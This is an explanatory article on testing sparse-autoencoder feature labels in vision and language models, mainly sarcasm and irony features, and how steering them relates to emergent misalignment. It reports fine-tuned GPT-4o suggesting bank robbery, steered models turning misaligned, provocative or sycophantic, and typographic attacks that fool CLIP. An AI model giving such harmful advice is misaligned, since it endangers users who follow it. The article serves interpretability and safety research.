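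Suppose a frog icon always adds 1.0 along one direction, and irony also adds activity of total length 1.0, but spread evenly over 100 directions because it takes so many forms. The irony then adds only 0.1 along each direction, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.4, the SAE gives the frog feature a value of 0.8 and every irony feature a value of zero, even though the icon and the irony were equally large in the model's activity.

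Real SAEs don't have such tidy directions, and nobody knows whether vision models spread irony out in this way. But the calculation is a reason to consider the icon first when a feature seems to represent an attitude. It also means that an SAE's lack of an irony feature would be poor evidence that the model has no information about irony.

A labeler could easily adapt Ma and colleagues' method. For a feature called "irony", they could paste the icon from its top images into fifty ordinary photographs without jokes or text. If the feature activates on most of them, the icon alone is enough to activate it, and the label is probably wrong. If the feature stays inactive, the labeler can make ironic memes without the icon, using different words and drawing styles, and see whether any activate it.

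## Changing the feature's strength to see what it does

Matched images and texts can show what activates a feature, but not whether the model does anything with it. To find that out, researchers change the feature's strength while the model is running and compare the outputs. They usually do this by steering or by ablation. Ferrando and colleagues used steering on an empty image to write labels, but it can also test a label that somebody has already written. The multiplier α sets the dose, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation takes away what the feature contributes to the model's activity h on the current input:

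h ← h − fᵢdᵢ

### How a feature's effect can differ from its label

A feature's effect on outputs depends on its decoder direction dᵢ and on how the model's later layers respond to that direction, so a label drawn from activating examples does not cover it. A language model learns to predict what comes next, so a feature that responds to one thing may make the model more likely to output whatever usually follows that thing.

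Suppose a vision-language model is describing an image, and an invented feature in it responds only to Pepe the Frog. If we ignore the layers in between, steering changes the score of each possible next word v by

α(u_v · dᵢ)

where u_v is the vector that the model uses to score that word. Let u_v · dᵢ be 0.3 for "frog" and 0.5 for "lol", and let α be 4. The scores rise by 1.2 and 2.0, which multiplies the odds of the two words, relative to an unaffected word, by about 3.3 and 7.4. Steering would mostly make this model joke, even though "Pepe the Frog" is a perfectly good description of what activates the feature. A complete label would mention both.

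### Written words in CLIP

The finance neuron in the 2021 version of CLIP responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". OpenAI found that making this neuron fire could cause CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words also often fooled the model, so a typographic attack requires only pen and paper.

The mistake may not support the label "piggy bank" over "finance", because CLIP chooses the best match from a list of class names. If "piggy bank" is the only name on the list related to money, any evidence of money will favor it. CLIP might have answered differently if the list had included "wallet" and "cash machine". Writing on an image also changes many neurons at once, so a typographic attack is weaker evidence about one neuron than changing that neuron's value directly.

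SAEs let researchers intervene on features that respond to text without changing the image. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on a CLIP image encoder. They took photographs from 100 classes and made a copy of each with a misleading word on it. They selected the features whose average activity was at least 1 higher on the copies, and added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 to one of these. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total, which they set to zero in CLIP's last layer.

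The table gives the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly on three benchmarks. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that inserts a learned token before the class name and doesn't change the image encoder.

| Defense | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
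| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Setting the features to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. The 25-point gain on the third benchmark is good evidence that these features, as a group, account for much of the effect of written words, but little evidence about any one of them. Some of the 495 could respond to white rectangles or sharp edges and contribute nothing to that effect, and the improvement would look the same.

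A labeler could test memes by setting this group of features to zero. If CLIP matches the frog in the flooded kitchen to "happiness" before the intervention and to "cartoon frog" after it, the words "feels good man" probably caused the first answer. Setting 495 random features to zero would be a sensible control.

Joseph and colleagues had less success with backgrounds. In one dataset of birds, water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, which misleads CLIP about the exceptions. Suppressing background features raised accuracy on the worst-performing group only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When the researchers allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to four percentage points, the worst group's accuracy rose to 36.6%. They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds become entangled with others as the image passes through the model. The water in the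 flooded kitchen might be hard to remove for the same reason.

### Features that seem to do nothing

Most of the features in this SAE had no clear effect on CLIP's answers. Joseph and colleagues set each of 12,000 features to a very high value and measured how the probabilities of 5,000 candidate words changed. Their score is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images. If steering moves nearly all the probability onto n words, split equally, the score is about 1/n. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words, and 1,322 features (11%) met this threshold. One feature moved all the probability to "dragon", while another spread it over "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

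The other 89% may still be useful. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature might work only together with others, or that the vocabulary might lack a word for what it represents, as it might for Pepe. A high score doesn't guarantee a coherent meaning, since a feature that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would count as steerable.

Even a feature with the right label can be active without affecting the answer. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that combines CLIP with a language model. When asked whether a cup was on a surface or in a hand, the model answered "on a surface", although features for knitted gloves were active and its attention was on the hand. It answered correctly when the question mentioned a mitten. For another image, which showed an elderly person standing with a walker, the model answered "sitting". Features for wheelchairs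 and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".

These cases are hand-picked, but the wheelchair ablation is convincing because the labels predicted which answer would change. Lim and colleagues also warn that a concept can reappear through a related feature after the first one is removed. If a model still mentions Pepe after a labeler ablates the "Pepe the Frog" feature, a feature for green cartoon characters may have compensated. The researchers therefore ablate groups of features that are active on the same parts of the output.

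### The sarcasm features in GPT-4o

The most detailed test of features with labels about irony was done on language models and used only text. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, makes it respond maliciously to unrelated questions. For example, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. It suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

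In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this change. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activity from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They measured how much each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts increased after the harmful training, averaged the increase over nine misaligned models, and ranked the features by that average. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

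They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed dose. For the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, they tried 15 doses and kept the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. These are the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment:

| Feature | Label |
|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire |
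| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction |
| #340 | "What not to do" |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration |
| #249 | Understatement |
| #269 | Scathing review |
| #573 | First-person narrative |

Three labels name sarcasm directly, and Wang and colleagues consider features #340, #249 and #269 loosely related to it. To label each feature, people and OpenAI's o3 model read the texts that activated it most strongly. These texts came from a collection of web pages and a collection of chats with AI models.

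The published examples could also fit other labels. For #89, the web examples are clearly satirical. One parodies a yoga class by telling readers to land on their necks, and another gives executives tips for creating a hostile workplace. But one of the chat examples plainly describes bad practice, with no obvious sarcasm. It comes from a game in which the model had to give the opposite of the right answer, and it describes a bad password as short and easy to guess.

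All six published examples for #31 contain the word "sarcastic" or "sarcasm". One of the web texts reports that a politician adopted "a sarcastic tone", and the chat texts begin with requests for something sarcastic. In Sperber and Wilson's terms, the web texts mostly mention sarcasm. The feature might respond much more to passages that somebody has described as sarcastic than to sarcasm that nobody points out, but six examples are too few to tell. The feature also activates on ordinary words and punctuation nearby, so it doesn't just detect the word.

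### A sarcastic character, harmful advice or both

A labeler could interpret features like #89 in at least three ways:

- **A sarcastic character.** The feature represents somebody who speaks sarcastically, whatever the subject. Wang and colleagues favor this interpretation and call #89, #31 and #55 "sarcastic persona" features. In the chat collection, all three were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant.
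- **Harmful advice.** The feature represents bad recommendations. Web pages seldom tell readers in earnest to ignore a serious danger, but satirists do it all the time, so the strongest examples would be satire even if the feature had nothing to do with tone.
- **A mixture.** The two occur together so often that the model, or the SAE, represents them with one direction.

The second interpretation makes sarcasm a confounder, like the frog in a feature labeled "white supremacy".

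Steering the original GPT-4o toward any of the ten directions made it give more misaligned answers, and steering the harmfully trained models away from them made those models give fewer. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while #31 could cause factual errors. The rate of satirical or absurd answers was most sensitive to #55.

The result for #55 is the best evidence that at least one of these features affects tone. The factual errors from #31 are ambiguous, because sarcastic remarks are often literally false. A grader that checks only the facts would mark "great weather" said in a hailstorm as an error, whether the speaker was joking or mistaken.

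The main misalignment score can't distinguish the interpretations either, because of how its rubric handles jokes. Wang and colleagues class satirical and absurd answers as incoherent and replace them with new samples. But under the rubric, the grader can't use this category for a harmful answer, even if the model seems to be joking, so harmful jokes count as misaligned.

Suppose that steering produces 100 answers, of which 20 are harmless jokes, 16 are harmful jokes, 8 are sincerely harmful and 56 are fine. The rubric excludes the 20 harmless jokes, so the score is 24/80, or 30%. The score would be the same with 8 harmful jokes and 16 sincerely harmful answers. The rubric is reasonable for measuring danger, because a user who follows harmful advice gets hurt whether or not it was a joke, but it isn't designed to test a label about sarcasm.

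Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice, and #55 was more active in them. The subtle advice tended to activate the "understatement" feature instead. This fits the labels quite well, but it is a correlation across a few models, with only one training run per dataset.

### Texts that would decide between them

A matched set could separate tone from harm, much as the frog images separate icon from stance. Here are four invented answers to someone who asks whether they can keep driving with squeaking brakes:

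| Answer | Sarcastic character predicts | Harmful advice predicts | Mixture predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, squeaking is normal. Have them checked next year." | inactive | active | somewhat active |
| "Sure, just turn up the radio. Who needs to stop?" | active | active | most active |
| "Have them checked, unless you find stopping overrated." | active | inactive | somewhat active |
| "Have them checked this week." | inactive | inactive | inactive |

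The satirical examples from the web all resemble the radio answer, where #31 should be active under every interpretation. A fifth text, such as "the mechanic replied sarcastically that she should have them checked", would test whether #31 responds to reports of sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues already have part of such a set. For each question in their advice datasets, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Measuring the features on these texts in the original GPT-4o, before any harmful training, would test how the features respond to bad advice in an earnest tone. Wang and colleagues did measure features on the training examples, and #31, #55 and #89 ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. But those ranks reflect how much each feature's activity increased after the harmful training, not how strongly it responded to bad advice in the original model.

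Harm and sarcasm also need to be separated in the outputs. Raters could judge each steered answer twice, once for whether following it would cause harm and once for whether it sounds sarcastic. A feature for a sarcastic character should make answers to harmless questions sarcastic too, while one for harmful advice should at least sometimes produce bad advice in an earnest tone.

### Political argument in, provocation out

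Another feature in an OpenAI model has clearly different descriptions for its inputs and its effect. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), GPT-5 described the texts that activated the feature most strongly as long political argumentation, including "emotionally charged public commentary". When the researchers steered with the feature, GPT-5 described the outputs as provocative and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. The researchers named the feature "provocative".

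The two descriptions overlap, since both involve strong emotion. But someone who labeled the feature "political argumentation" from its examples would not have expected it to be the strongest feature tested for making a model misaligned. It was also the strongest for making a model validate a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, which has even less to do with politics.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the feature by estimating effects first. They took prompts to which a model had given both good and bad answers. For each feature, they approximated how much less likely an answer would become if the feature's part of the activity went back to its average:

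δ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

In this formula, a is the model's activity, ā is its average over many prompts, and g measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activity. If g · dᵢ is −0.2 and the activity along dᵢ is 3 above average, δ is 0.6, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.6. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. Subtracting δ for the good answer from δ for the bad one shows which features favored the bad one.

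The estimate assumes that g stays roughly constant as the feature changes, so the researchers checked it by steering the model with the top 100 features. They found more features that controlled misalignment in this group than among the 100 features whose activity differed most between a misaligned and an aligned model. Wang and colleagues chose their 1,000 candidates by a similar difference in activity, so they may have missed features with strong effects. Sarcasm may be prominent in their list partly because of how they searched.

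### The same test on four open-weight models

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on models whose weights anyone can download (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and, for comparison, on good advice in the same field. They then selected 25 to 39 features per model from those that the harmful training strengthened most, mainly by labels about jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its rules), harm, manipulation or sarcasm.

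They steered the models trained on good advice, and GPT-4o mini graded 240 answers for each feature and dose. The rates below are the highest with no more than 10% of answers incoherent:

| Model | Misalignment from the strongest feature | Sarcasm or parody feature | Misalignment from that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | Sarcastic Aside Generator | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 35% | Sarcastic Praise | 10% |
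| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | Irreverent Parody Voice | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | Exaggerated Sarcastic Praise | 10% |

The 62% came from a feature for "evil" or uncensored jailbreak characters. It is well above the 35% that harmful training produced in that model.

Every model had at least one sarcasm or parody feature that could cause misaligned answers, so the finding was not limited to GPT-4o. The effects were modest, and features for jailbreaks, domination or propaganda had larger effects in most of the models. The judge had no category for satire, so the rates of misaligned answers don't show how many of the harmful answers were jokes.

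The labels did help predict effects. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features per model, drawn at random from those that the harmful training had strengthened most. The highest misalignment rates for these features averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features selected by label. Still, only a fifth of the features selected by label could cause emergent misalignment.

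Suppressing features gave a different ranking. In the models trained on harmful legal advice, subtracting the sarcasm feature cut misalignment from 21% to 5% in Qwen and from 17% to 7% in Gemma 2, but only from 25% to 21% in Gemma 3. Subtracting Machiavellian Strategist, Qwen's strongest feature for causing misalignment, cut it only to 18%. A labeler who only strengthened or only suppressed features would be misled about which feature mattered.

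Gemma 2's Sarcastic Praise feature was among the five that increased most after training in all three fields. The training answers were subtly harmful, and their creators had filtered out the overtly harmful ones, so there is little reason to think the answers were satirical. This is some evidence that the feature represents more than a sarcastic tone. The result is also compatible with the feature representing a sarcastic character who can give bad advice without sounding sarcastic.

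### Tracing features back to web documents

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of web text that most activates these features. They took one million web documents, spread equally over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity over the whole document and examined the top 1,000.

The documents retrieved for many features included stories about villains, domination and coercive control, along with fan pages about fictional characters. The documents for sarcasm features covered many topics and genres but shared irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some features with documents this varied, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the strongest activity. This suggests that the features respond to tone rather than harmful advice, because a feature for bad advice would presumably activate most on subjects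 where people give advice. But the top 1,000 documents are only the strongest 0.1% of the sample, so sincere bad advice could still activate these features more weakly.

The models may not have learned from the retrieved documents. The companies behind these models have not published their training data, so the researchers used an open collection as a substitute. A feature's high activity on a document also doesn't show that such documents created the feature. Testing that would require training a model with those documents added or removed, which was beyond the researchers' budget.

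The researchers tested whether the documents could make a model misaligned. Training on human-written documents about villains and abuse, paired with suitable prompts, produced a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on these gave a misalignment rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents. The content therefore mattered, but so did either the question-and-answer format or the model-written style. None of the three features behind these training sets was a sarcasm feature, so the experiment doesn't show what training on ironic text would do.

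### Strong doses and shared effects

Steering often pushes a model into states that ordinary inputs may never produce. Wang and colleagues used strengths from 0.4 to 0.75 times the typical size of the model's activity, applying the same push at every token. Joseph and colleagues set each feature to 150 on every patch of an image. A feature that never exceeds 9 on real images might do something at 150 that it never does in normal use. Researchers can learn more by testing several strengths, including values the feature reaches naturally, and by ablating the feature on inputs where it is already active.

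Side effects can also distort the comparison between features. The 62% for Gemma 3 came at a dose that left 9.6% of answers incoherent, just under the limit. Each reported rate is the best of several doses, which makes it slightly too high on average. A rate of 10% over 240 answers has a standard error of about two percentage points, and probably more because the answers came from only eight questions. The sarcasm features of the four models are therefore too close to rank.

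Very different features can change the same score. Adding a feature labeled "polite uncertainty markers" to Gemma 2 reduced misalignment after harmful medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes helpful-assistant features that become less active after training on bad advice and are causally linked to good behavior. So if subtracting a sarcasm feature makes a model safer, the feature may represent sarcasm, or it may instead interfere with the model's usual role as an assistant.

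A stricter test is whether the label predicts both what will change and what won't. Suppose a vision-language model describes a harmless Pepe meme as hateful, and a feature labeled "hateful use of the frog" is active. If the label is right, ablating the feature should remove the remark about hate, but the model should still recognize Pepe, and its descriptions of hateful images without frogs shouldn't change. If the model also stops mentioning the frog, a better label is probably just "the frog".
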